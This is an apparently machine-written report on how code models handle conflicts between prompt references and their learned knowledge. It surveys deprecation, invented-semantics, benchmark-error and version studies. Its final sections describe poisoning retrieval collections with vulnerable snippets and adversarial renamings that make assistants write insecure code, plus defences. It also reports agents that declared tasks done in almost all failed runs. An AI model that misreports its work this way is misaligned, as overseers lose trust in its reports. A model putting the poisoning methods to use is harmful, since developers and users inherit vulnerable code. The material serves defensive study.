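# Whether code models follow an authoritative reference or their own knowledge when the two conflict

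## What a conflict between a reference and a model's coding knowledge is

A code model is a language model that writes, edits or reviews computer programs. It learns to do this from a very large amount of existing code. Besides the request, its prompt usually includes material that developers want it to follow, such as library documentation, an approved solution, a test suite or a file of house rules. Sometimes this material contradicts what the model learned in training, and the resulting program can seldom agree with both.

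Suppose a project has a rule file headed "ground truth", with an instruction to store passwords as plain MD5 hashes. MD5 very quickly turns any text into a short string of fixed length, so a thief who steals the strings can run huge numbers of guesses through it and look for matches. Without the rule file, the model writes code that adds a random value, called a salt, to each password, so that two users with the same password get different strings. The code also uses a deliberately slow hash, so that each guess takes the thief longer.

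Official guidance supports the model here. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard for login systems, require a salt and a hashing scheme with an adjustable cost factor. In *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Whited (2026) calls MD5 obsolete, also rules out fast hashes such as SHA-256, and recommends Argon2, a slow hash.

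The project is fictional, but developers do steer coding agents with files named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or .cursorrules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 such files that found security-related content in 14.8% of them. Some of these files contain bad advice. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found hard-coded secrets, exposed paths and contradictory instructions that could lead to insecure code, though together these made up only about 1.5% of the coded instances.

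The example's assumption about the model also has support. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) collected code for security-sensitive tasks from nine open-weight models, including Codestral, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. All 41 model-written samples for password storage used a strong, slow hash, and none used bare MD5 or the related SHA-1.

### The parts of a conflict

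The slow salted hash is the model's *coding prior*, which is what it does on a coding task when the prompt contains no reference. Most papers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters that training adjusts. A *reference* is material in the prompt that the model should treat as correct, either because the prompt labels it as correct or because of the kind of material it is, as with a test suite that has no heading. The heading "ground truth" is an *authority label*, the words that indicate how far the model should trust the reference. "Official documentation" and "notes from a colleague, may be out of date" are also authority labels.

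A *conflict* exists where the reference and the prior require different outputs. This report calls it *deference* when the model follows the reference and writes MD5, and *override* when it follows its prior and writes the slow salted hash. A *poisoned reference* is one that an experimenter or attacker has deliberately put an error into. A developer may copy the same sentence about MD5 from a 2009 forum post into a rule file. That file is not poisoned in this sense, but the model has no obvious way to tell the difference.

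How a model defers depends on its job. A *writer* produces or edits code, and it defers by writing a function that calls MD5. A *critic* reviews code for faults, and it defers by reporting the Argon2 call in a colleague's correct code as a violation of the rule file. A *judge* gives a verdict or a score, often by comparing an answer with a reference solution, and it defers by failing the Argon2 submission because the reference solution uses MD5.

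*That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a conflict before testing small Llama 3 models on Python tasks. It splits the prompt x into a context c and a query q, so that x = (c, q). The prior of a model M is its output on the query alone, M(q). A conflict is a context c′ that is incompatible with that output. The experimenter then runs M(c′, q) and classifies the result as matching the prior, matching the context, or matching neither cleanly.

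In the password example, q is the request for a storage function and c′ is the rule file. Code that hashes passwords only with MD5 counts as deference, and code that uses only a slow salted hash counts as override. Salted SHA-256 goes in the third class, as would a program that runs MD5 first and feeds the result into bcrypt, a slow hash.

Under this definition, whether a conflict exists depends on the model as well as the document. If a model already wrote MD5 without the rule file, the same file would create no conflict, and the model's MD5 output would not show whether it defers to the reference. An experimenter therefore has to run q alone on the model under test before calling anything a conflict. M(q) is also rarely a single fixed output. A model that samples its answers might produce bcrypt nine times and SHA-256 the tenth, in which case rates describe the prior better than a single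 program does.

The definition also leaves correctness out. Bae and colleagues stress that an output that matches the prior may be wrong. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 Python tasks to seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, with no reference in the prompt. Depending on the tool, between 73% and 90% of the snippets contained at least one vulnerability, though the exact rates are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o did part of the detection. None of the snippets used MD5, but many hashed passwords with fast SHA-256, and many left out the salt unless the task description asked for one. A rule file requiring Argon2 would conflict with priors like these, and the file would be right.

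### Opposite cases, opposite behaviour

Software libraries change after a model's training ends. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed the function `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and directs users to `numpy.histogram`. A model trained on older code may still write the old call, which now fails. If the prompt contains the current documentation, the model should follow it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 270 real library updates like this one, and a model that relies on its outdated knowledge gets the task wrong on every one of them.

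With the MD5 file, the model should do the reverse, because its own knowledge is sound and the reference is faulty. A useful model would write the slow hash, or at least stop and point out the problem.

Correct documentation and a poisoned file can look almost the same in a prompt, because each appears to state with authority that the familiar way of doing something is out of date. A model that always defers to the reference will score perfectly on correct documentation and fail on every poisoned file, and a model that always overrides it will do the opposite. A good score on only one of the two is therefore not evidence of good judgement. A study would need to test the same model on both, ideally with prompts that differ only in whether the reference is true.

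### How often "correct" references are wrong

Faulty references are too common to ignore. The best recent evidence comes from SciCode, a benchmark of 80 research problems in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and mathematics. Each problem is divided into steps, and each step has tests that compare a program's numerical output with a stored answer. Leaderboards and government evaluators treat those answers as correct.

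Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, had domain experts rework all 65 problems in the test set. They found 263 defects, including 192 that caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions. Those 192 affected 58 of the 64 problems that could be repaired. The auditors dropped the remaining problem because it had no unique answer. Proofreading would have missed most of these 192 defects, because recognising 150 of them took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

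In the largest group, 77 defects, the answer key depended on a convention that the prompt didn't state. For example, the final step in one matrix factorization problem can flip a sign or not. Both choices are mathematically valid, but only one matched the key. Another 33 defects were wrong answers in the key, such as a minus sign that should have been a plus in a recurrence for rotation coefficients. In 22 cases, the grading depended on random numbers, sometimes on one particular sequence of them. Thirteen tolerances were too tight, including one finer than standard floating-point arithmetic can achieve. In nine cases, the stored answer contradicted the problem's text.

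Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models from mid-2026 on both the original and corrected versions. On the corrected version, accuracy on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Accuracy on whole problems, which requires every step to be correct, rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. GPT-5.6 Sol's step accuracy rose from 58.2% to 98.3%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 59.2% to 89.5%. The ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth in whole-problem accuracy.

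False answers don't account for all of that jump. Many corrections added a missing convention to the prompt, so the models also had a fuller specification the second time. The reviewers were the paper's authors, and most scores come from single runs. But every model gained at least 29 points on steps, which is far too much to attribute to run-to-run variation. A judge that deferred to the original SciCode answers would have failed a great deal of correct code, whether those answers were false or only depended on a convention the prompt didn't state.

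Errors in a benchmark also affect later work that relies on it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode's tests as a hidden answer key to grade an AI code auditor. Citing the audit by Hu and colleagues, the paper acknowledges that some of the code it labelled defective may be correct. An auditor would have been marked wrong for correctly approving such code.

SciCode also contains an example of the opposite failure, in which the specification was sound and the models overrode it. One problem specifies a non-standard version of a finite-element method, a way of solving differential equations on a mesh. Without the benchmark's expert background notes, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all silently replaced that version with the textbook one. When the notes restated the equations at the point of implementation, the models followed them.

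### Measuring deference

The most direct measure is the *adoption rate*, which is the share of conflict cases in which the output depends on something that only the reference supplies. MD5 works well for this because models seldom choose it for passwords unprompted. A model can follow the reference and still write broken code. Ashik and colleagues count an update as adopted if the program at least partly takes it up, for instance by calling the recommended function with the wrong arguments, and they check separately whether the adopting programs run.

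It is harder to show that a reference caused an error. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 password-storage tasks under three conditions: with no reference, with a correct reference that requires a slow salted hash, and with the poisoned MD5 file. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Condition | Secure storage | Plain MD5 | Other weak storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 80 | 2 | 18 |
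| Correct reference | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Poisoned reference | 35 | 60 | 5 |

The model produced 65 insecure programs out of 100 with the poisoned file and 20 with no file, so the file increased the number by 65 − 20 = 45.

Subtracting the correct-reference row instead gives 65 − 6 = 59, which overstates the harm because it includes 14 failures that come from lacking a correct reference. The model makes those even when it has no reference at all.

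MD5 appears in 58 more programs with the reference file than without it, but only 45 more programs are insecure. In the other 13, on balance, the model swapped one weak method for another when given the file. Two tasks came out as MD5 even without the file, so only 98 are conflicts. If those two come out as MD5 again, the model followed the file in 58 of 98 conflicts, an adoption rate of 59%. An article could put 65%, 59% or 45% in its headline from this table, but only 45% is an estimate of the damage.

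Subtracting one condition's total from another's gives a net difference, which can hide changes in both directions, so good designs run the same tasks under every condition and compare the results task by task. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 538 Python bug-repair problems. The reference was a diagnosis of the bug, which was correct in one condition, confidently wrong in another and absent in the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 485 programs with the correct diagnosis and 323 with the wrong one. It repaired 175 with the correct diagnosis but not the wrong one, and 13 with the wrong one but not the correct one. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the totals were 518 and 459, and the paired counts were 68 and 9.

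Jaiswal and colleagues go too far in reading the 175 and the 68 as cases of blind obedience. As the hypothetical table shows, both counts start from the correct diagnosis, so they include bugs that the model could never have found unaided. The no-diagnosis condition would separate those bugs from cases of obedience, but the paper gives no paired counts for it. The paper does report that the wrong diagnosis pushed pass rates below the no-diagnosis level for the open-weight models (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), which is better evidence of harm.

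Security researchers meet the same problem when they poison a collection of code examples from which a model retrieves help. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) pairs each of its 85 poisoned snippets with a benign one matched by programming language and type of weakness. It reports how often the weakness appears with the benign snippets, and notes that a raw rate of weak outputs cannot by itself show that poisoning was the cause. This control corresponds to the middle row of the table. Unlike a bare prompt, it keeps the amount and kind of supplied material constant, but it does not show what the model would have written without an example.

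The prompt can shift all of these counts. A comment such as "bug inserted here" in a poisoned function makes override easy, so experimenters practise *sanitisation*, which means removing comments, names and labels that give away the error or the test. *Task framing* matters because it affects whether an output counts as a mistake. When a model is asked to translate the MD5 function into another language, its task is to preserve what the function does, so MD5 in the output is hard to call a mistake. The same output is a failure if the model is given that function and asked to write secure password storage from scratch.

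## When correct documentation contradicts what the model learned

When the reference is right, the model should defer to it. It should also follow a stipulated change, where an experimenter invents a variant of a programming language and asks the model to work within it. Stale knowledge is common enough for this to matter. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions involved deprecated APIs. An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and a deprecated one is being phased out or has already been removed.

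### Swapped names and swapped operators

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays the list, so all later code has to use each name in place of the other.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* on 1,000 functions from GitHub, each of which had a short description and used at least two built-in functions. They added a line above each function that swapped the names of two of those built-ins, so the original body was now wrong and a version with the two names exchanged was right. They then measured which of the two bodies each model gave the higher probability.

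Every model preferred the wrong body every time, for an accuracy of zero. The strength of this preference mostly grew with model size in the OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, but showed roughly no trend in the CodeGen models, which specialise in code. Chat models did not expose probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models scored 10–18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored under 4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

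Scores that far below chance mean that the models reliably picked the program that looked like ordinary Python. Still, the test is harsh, because nothing in the completion prompt points out the swap, and a line that exchanges `len` and `print` doesn't look like a serious specification. A model could fail by missing the line or by not applying it.

In later experiments, the prompt states the change explicitly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote formal rules for a small C-like language and then altered them. In one variant, familiar operators swap meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replace the operators and keywords. The model receives the rules and a program and must predict the final value of every variable. The table shows accuracy on short human-written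 programs, with ranges where two notations for the rules gave different scores.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75–77% | 2–3% | 48–56% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7–71% | 82–86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41–63% | 84–95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |

The last two columns distinguish a conflict from a gap in knowledge. With an unfamiliar symbol, a model only has to look up the rule, but with a swapped plus sign it also has to override what it learned. Most models lost far more accuracy with swapped symbols. They could read the notation, since most scored close to 100% when matching rules with plain-English descriptions. Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled Llama's accuracy under ordinary rules but didn't change it under swapped ones.

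Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect score shows that a model can follow rules that contradict its training, at least in short programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, Gemini scored 69% under ordinary rules and only 26–39% under swapped ones. Long programs are hard even under ordinary rules, and each extra line gives the model another chance to revert to an operator's usual meaning.

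Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order in their follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They gave open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters an easier task, which was to decide whether a program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks. On the human-written programs, swapped operators lowered scores by a median of 19 points and unfamiliar symbols lowered them by 32.

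The task probably explains the reversal. One sixth of the programs were valid. The rest were split equally among five errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting `break` or `continue` outside a loop. The swap doesn't change `break`, `continue` or the remainder sign, so only the division-by-zero programs depend directly on a symbol with a new meaning. They make up 17% of the total, and the strongest models lost about 20 points. The unfamiliar symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, so they affected more of the test. With one of the two rule notations, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% under ordinary rules and 98% with unfamiliar symbols, which shows it could read the rules well, but it scored 77% when the familiar operators were swapped.

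Newer general-purpose models also occasionally follow what they learned over what the prompt says. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 short logic and circuit problems, seven of which redefined an operator or a gate. Haiku and ChatGPT each got six of those seven right and Gemini got five, but seven problems are too few to rank the models. When one prompt defined AB to mean A + B, ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression as though AB still meant "A and B". Haiku got that problem right but rejected a prompt that described a NAND gate as behaving like an AND gate, which the researchers marked wrong. In a real circuit manual, though, that description might well be a misprint, and an engineer would want to hear about it.

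### Invented deprecations

These experiments asked models to choose code or work out what it does, whereas Bae and colleagues asked them to write it. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B) solve Python problems, and recorded which functions and operators each solution used. Then they posed the problem again with a notice that one of those functions or operators was no longer available. Each conflict is therefore with the tested model's own prior, as their definition of a conflict requires.

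The notices came in three kinds. Function deprecation removes a function, such as `sorted`. Function replacement also offers a substitute, `new_sorted`, with the same arguments and behavior. Operator deprecation removes an operator, such as `+`. Each notice began with one of three randomly chosen framings: a plain statement about Python, a statement about "the most recent version of Python", or an invitation to imagine a language that is like Python except for this change. The first two framings make false claims. Python has not removed `+`, so it is reasonable for a model to keep using it after reading that it has been removed. The totals combine such cases with real failures to follow a stipulation.

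For the two kinds of removal, Bae and colleagues counted a program as following the notice if it did not contain the removed item, and as following the prior if it did. For replacement, they counted a program as following the notice only if it used the new name and not the old one. They put programs with both names or neither in a separate class. The table shows the share of programs that followed the notice, whether or not they worked.

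| Invented change | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

All three models mostly kept to what they had learned, but the larger the model, the more often it deferred to each kind of notice. In question answering, size had the opposite effect. When the prompt gave a country the wrong capital in a plain statement, the 1B model repeated the error in 47.7% of cases, the 3B model in 7.6% and the 8B model in 0.5%. Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models keep more closely to what they learned, without making an exception for code, and they list the same finding for code generation among their contributions, although their own code results show the opposite.

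One possible reason is that following a deprecation notice takes more skill than repeating a false capital, which only requires copying a word. To write a program without `sorted`, a model has to find another way to sort, and a small model may keep the old function because it can't write the program without it. The test results fit this explanation. About three quarters of the programs in which the 1B model dropped a removed function failed, compared with about a fifth for the 8B model.

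The sorting rule also overstates deference, because it counts any program that leaves the function out. A model that happens to choose a different solution the second time, or that produces a broken fragment, gets the same label as one that avoided the function because of the notice. Bae and colleagues report no control in which the models answer the unchanged problem twice, so some of the 5% or 17% may be chance. Function replacement is a stricter test, because a name like `new_sorted` can only come from the notice. The 8B model used only the new name in 25.7% of programs and mixed old and new names in another 13.8%, none of which passed the tests.

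### Reading and steering the choice inside the model

Bae and colleagues also looked for the conflict in the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes on to the next. For each layer, they took the activations h at the first token (word fragment) of the answer and trained a simple classifier on them, called a linear probe:

P(y | h) = σ(w · h + b)

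Here y indicates whether the answer relies on the prior or on the notice, w and b are the weights the probe learns, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

The probe reached roughly 100% accuracy for all three models when its training and test data both came from code. However, the code dataset held 234 statements with a conflict and 234 without one, so the probe may only have detected that the prompt contained a deprecation notice. That is much easier than predicting how the model will respond to the notice.

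The 80.65% in the paper's abstract comes from a harder test, in which the researchers trained the probe on question answering and applied it to code. Chance is 50%. The 8B model reached 80.65% at layer 20 and 73% at the next layer, but stayed close to 50% at most others. The 3B model never got much above 60%, and it scored 28% at layer 23, so the pattern that marked a conflict in questions about capitals and Olympic winners tended to mark the absence of one in code. Bae and colleagues see these results as early evidence that larger models represent conflict in a general way. However, the evidence is a narrow peak in one model, and picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results tends to inflate the accuracy.

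They then tried to change the outcome by editing the activations, a method called activation steering. Let u be the average activation on prompts with a conflict, v the average on ordinary prompts, and θ the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The steering vector is the part of the difference that lies along θ:

s = ((u − v) · θ) θ

Adding s should push the model towards its prior, and subtracting s should push it towards the notice. The success rate is the share of answers not already on the intended side that switched to it.

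Steering the 8B model's code with a probe trained on question answering switched 25% of eligible answers towards the prior and 9.2% towards the notice, or 12.6% overall. The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the success rate and gives no baseline. A developer with new documentation would want to steer the model towards the notice. Probes trained on code did that for 6% to 24% of eligible answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of those switches may be damaged code, because a missing function counts as following the notice.

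### Adopting a change and using it correctly

Ashik and colleagues tested models with real documentation, which gives much more detail than a one-line notice about `sorted`. It lists a function's arguments, describes what it returns and gives examples. They used 270 updates to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas, made up of 45 deprecations, 128 modifications and 97 additions. The updates came from versions released after December 2023, and all eleven models had earlier training cutoffs: DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama in three sizes each, four DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the updated function, first with only a brief description of the change and then with the full documentation as well.

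| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that adopt the change | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Adopting programs that run | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| All programs that adopt the change and run | about 34% | about 58% |

The middle row makes the models look better than they are because it leaves out every program that ignored the update. The bottom row adds up the paper's counts over all programs. It still overstates the models' success, because a program that runs without an error can compute the wrong thing.

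A program counts as adopting a change even if it uses the change only partially. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged adoption and agreed with human annotators 91.4% of the time. Using a function correctly also requires getting the names, order and types of its arguments right and handling its return value correctly. A model can copy a function's name from the documentation and fill in everything else from memory. One of GPT-4o mini's programs called SciPy's new `cubature` function with a rule named `genz-malek`. Ashik and colleagues describe the rule as invented, but the name is one letter different from `genz-malik`, a rule that SciPy does have.

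Modified functions were the hardest of the three kinds. With full documentation, models adopted 87.14% of modifications, and 58.19% of the adopting programs ran. A deprecation gives the model a new name to use, whereas a modification often keeps the old name and changes one argument, so the familiar call still looks right. Even with the best prompt Ashik and colleagues tried, 43.4% of the failures to adopt a modification called the right function but ignored its changed arguments. For CodeLlama 13B, only 14% of the adopting programs for modified functions ran with the documentation, down from 42% without it.

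Increasing model size improved adoption of updates more reliably than it improved execution. GPT-4o mini did best overall, adopting 98.61% of updates, and 76.63% of the resulting programs ran. The DeepSeek-R1 models readily adopted new functions, but when they were given documentation, fewer than half of the resulting programs ran, even at 32 billion parameters.

Ashik and colleagues also tried to improve the results by prompting. Asking the models to reason before writing did little. Adding self-reflection, an instruction to check the finished code against a list and rewrite it if any check failed, did more. The checks included whether the removed function was gone and whether any argument was made up. Together the two methods raised the executable rate from 66% to about 74%, a relative gain of 11.33%. Modified and new functions gained about 17% each and deprecated ones only 2%. Adoption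 hardly changed, as it was already high. Some of the benefit may come from repeating the requirements at the end of the prompt, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of checking.

With this best prompt, 195 programs still failed to adopt the update and 781 adopted it but failed to run. Among the 195, 42.1% left out what the update required, 16.4% used the old API, and 12.3% mixed old and new. Among the 781, 26.6% failed because of wrong arguments and 16% because of false assumptions about the function's behaviour, but 47.9% failed because of syntax errors and similar mistakes unrelated to the update. So a good part of the low executable rate reflects weak coding ability rather than reliance on prior knowledge.

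### Gaps in knowledge

New functions are the weakest example of a conflict, because a model that has never seen a function has no outdated version of it in memory. With only a brief description, the model has to guess the arguments, so a low score in that condition shows a lack of information. Once the documentation was in the prompt, adoption of new functions averaged about 97%.

A gap in the model's knowledge can still turn into a conflict if the model knows something similar. NumPy 2.0 added `unique_values`, a function that resembles the older `unique`. GPT-4o mini had the documentation for the new function and instructions to check its work, but it still called `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

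Some of the deprecations may not be conflicts either. Ashik and colleagues note that 27 of the 45 deprecated APIs predate December 2023, so the models may already have known the replacements. The study did not test the models without a reference, which could have shown whether they did. The 128 modifications are therefore the best evidence on real conflicts, and the models did worst on them.

Stronger models can close knowledge gaps very effectively if they can run their code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents a specification and an interpreter for four deliberately awkward languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. GPT-5.4, with a very high reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%.

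The best agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, and tested the output, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When the researchers banned this, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. The workaround let the agents meet an unfamiliar specification through the language they used best, so it would help much less if the specification redefined Python.

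### Version numbers

Many projects run on old versions of their libraries, so the right code depends on the version. Ashik and colleagues cite GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark of version-specific Python problems. The leading models at the time solved 48–51% of the problems.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, the model fills in a missing call in real code from GitHub. A description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the exact library version made no measurable difference.

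A version number helps a model only if the model remembers which functions belonged to which version, and models learn from code of all versions mixed together. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore the instruction. Documentation gives the answer directly, so it can help even a model that confuses versions. A rule file that contains only "use NumPy 1.26" relies on knowledge that these models lack.

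GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. In most errors, the model used a real function from the right library that didn't fit the task. A smaller but persistent group of errors were what Cipollone and colleagues call anachronisms, such as arguments that would have been correct in another version. The models answered without tools or prior reasoning, both of which might have helped.

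### Agents that can look things up

Cipollone and colleagues defend this restriction. They argue that an agent checks the documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and that an outdated call that still runs gives it no reason to check. Whether agents check seems to depend heavily on the situation.

Agents upgrading a library have reason to suspect a change, and they often investigate. *Update from Hell* (2026) recorded what agents did in 203 upgrade tasks. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Codex software consulted documentation or release notes in 97 tasks and inspected the installed library or its source code in 172. The same model in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool consulted documentation in only 18 tasks but inspected the library in 151. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code consulted documentation in 79 tasks and inspected the library in 180. The installed code is arguably the better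 reference, since it can't be out of date. These counts don't show whether the agents followed what they read.

Agents behave very differently when they have done a task before and aren't told about the change. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) tested six models from late 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, as agents using simple calendar, task and mail services. In one case, an agent schedules an event and lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`, and the agent gets a similar request. If the agent uses `attendees` again, the service accepts the call without an error but drops the participants.

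When agents could find complete documentation with one search, those new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of cases, while those that had learned the old version succeeded in 26–49%. The 49% comes from tests where the agent didn't need to search because the tool definition in its prompt already listed the new field or values. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done.

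This conflict is with something earlier in the conversation and has little to do with the models' training. The newcomers' results show that the same models can follow the new definition. A single success with the old version was enough to stop most of them from checking, and at most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not anything had changed.

Agents did fall back on training habits when the documentation didn't explain what a number meant. Agents without experience always succeeded when the service counted January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it counted January as month 0. Announcing the update barely helped experienced agents. Having them read back the stored result after each change was effective, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

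## When the supplied code or tests are faulty

When the supplied code or tests are faulty, models tend to rely on them too much. They often reproduce the fault, even on tasks where they would have written correct code from a correct example. This is the opposite of the mistake a model makes when it keeps calling an outdated function despite correct documentation, which comes from relying too much on its own knowledge.

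Such a fault reaches a finished program only if a tool selects the faulty code for the prompt, the model imitates it, and the checks on the result miss the fault.

### How faulty code gets into the prompt

Many coding tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of code for examples that resemble the developer's request and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Gadey and colleagues mixed 85 poisoned snippets into a collection of 12,053 clean entries, making up only 0.7% of the total. Each snippet did what one of 85 requests asked for but contained a security weakness, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker run their own database commands. For all 85 requests, the matching poisoned snippet appeared in the top three results, even when the requests were reworded.

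That perfect score depends on a close match between snippet and request. On 50 tasks that the snippets did not target, a poisoned snippet reached the top three results only eight times, though in six of those cases the model then wrote code with the weakness. Even a small share of poisoned snippets can therefore compromise a request that the attacker has predicted, but most other requests will not retrieve them.

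A model usually has no way to identify who wrote the code in its prompt. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed seven major coding assistants and found that all of them gather code from a project automatically and none let the developer view, limit or log what they gather. Assistants typically merge these snippets into one prompt without marking their origin, so they present a stranger's contribution the same way as the developer's own file.

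Prompts that combine code from different sources can cause errors even when all the code is correct. Štorek and colleagues searched for edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as new variable names, but lead models to write vulnerable code. Across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, these edits succeeded in 52% of cases on average. Because the search targeted edits that cause failures, this rate applies to a determined attacker, and ordinary renaming should do far less harm.

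### Imitation

Gadey and colleagues tested three fairly small open-weight models with reasoning switched off. The table shows how many of the 85 programs contained the weakness the attacker had chosen. For the last column, the prompt also included security advice from a defence called CodeGuarder.

| Model | Poisoned snippet | Poisoned snippet and security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
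| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

When given clean snippets instead of poisoned ones, Code Llama still wrote the weakness into 25 programs. The poison therefore led to 54 more programs with the weakness, an increase of 64 percentage points. The paper gives this baseline only for Code Llama, so the net effect on the other two models is unknown.

The effect also depends on the weakness. On ten C tasks that needed input validation, Code Llama left it out every time with the poisoned snippet and never with the clean one. On ten tasks prone to cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a script that an attacker has inserted, it wrote vulnerable code ten times with the poisoned snippet and six times with the clean one, so it would often have made that mistake anyway. Qwen and Code Llama were hardest to mislead on deserialization, which means turning stored data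 back into program objects. With poisoned snippets, each wrote the weakness in five of ten cases, and Code Llama did so in three of ten even with clean snippets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also wrote the deserialization weakness in five of ten cases, but it did slightly better on input validation, leaving it out in four of ten.

Code Llama wrote the weakness in 79 programs when the poisoned snippets included comments falsely describing the code as safe, and in 77 without those comments. The code was enough by itself, but the rate without the comments was so high that they could have added little to it.

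To see how closely the models had copied the poisoned snippets, Gadey and colleagues used CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two programs' wording, syntax and data flow from 0 to 1. The outputs scored between 0.59 and 0.62. Qwen's outputs scored 0.594, compared with 0.169 against the clean originals.

That gap is good evidence of copying, but little evidence about the weakness itself. If each poisoned snippet differed from its original by only a line or two, Qwen's output would be about equally similar to both. The two versions must therefore differ in many other ways, and Qwen's output resembled the poisoned version in those respects too. With the security advice, similarity to the poisoned snippet fell only to about 0.5, even though half of Qwen's weaknesses disappeared. The models seem to have kept borrowing from the snippet while repairing some of its faults.

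The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons because they vary with the model used to judge whether each program contains the weakness. GLM-5.1 flagged 80% of Qwen's programs without the advice and 40% with it. A second judge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, flagged 100% without the advice and 61% with it.

### Putting security advice beside the faulty example

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, introduced CodeGuarder, which breaks a request into smaller tasks and looks up past vulnerabilities in similar code. It then adds an explanation of each vulnerability and an example of the fix to the prompt. In one case, GPT-4o had copied `sprintf`, a C function that can write past the end of the memory set aside for its output, from a retrieved example. When the prompt included a warning about `sprintf`, GPT-4o used `snprintf`, which enforces a size limit.

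Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B on tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. The table shows the average share of programs that an automatic detector classified as secure.

| Retrieved code | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned by an attacker who knows the requests | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poisoned by an attacker who doesn't | 60.1% | 73.2% |

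The paper's abstract reports a 31.53% improvement for the middle row, which is a relative increase equal to 16 percentage points. The same advice added 12 points with clean retrieval, so most of the benefit does not depend on poisoning. The attacker who knew the requests lowered security by about 10 points without the advice and by 6.6 points with it, so the advice undid roughly a third of the damage.

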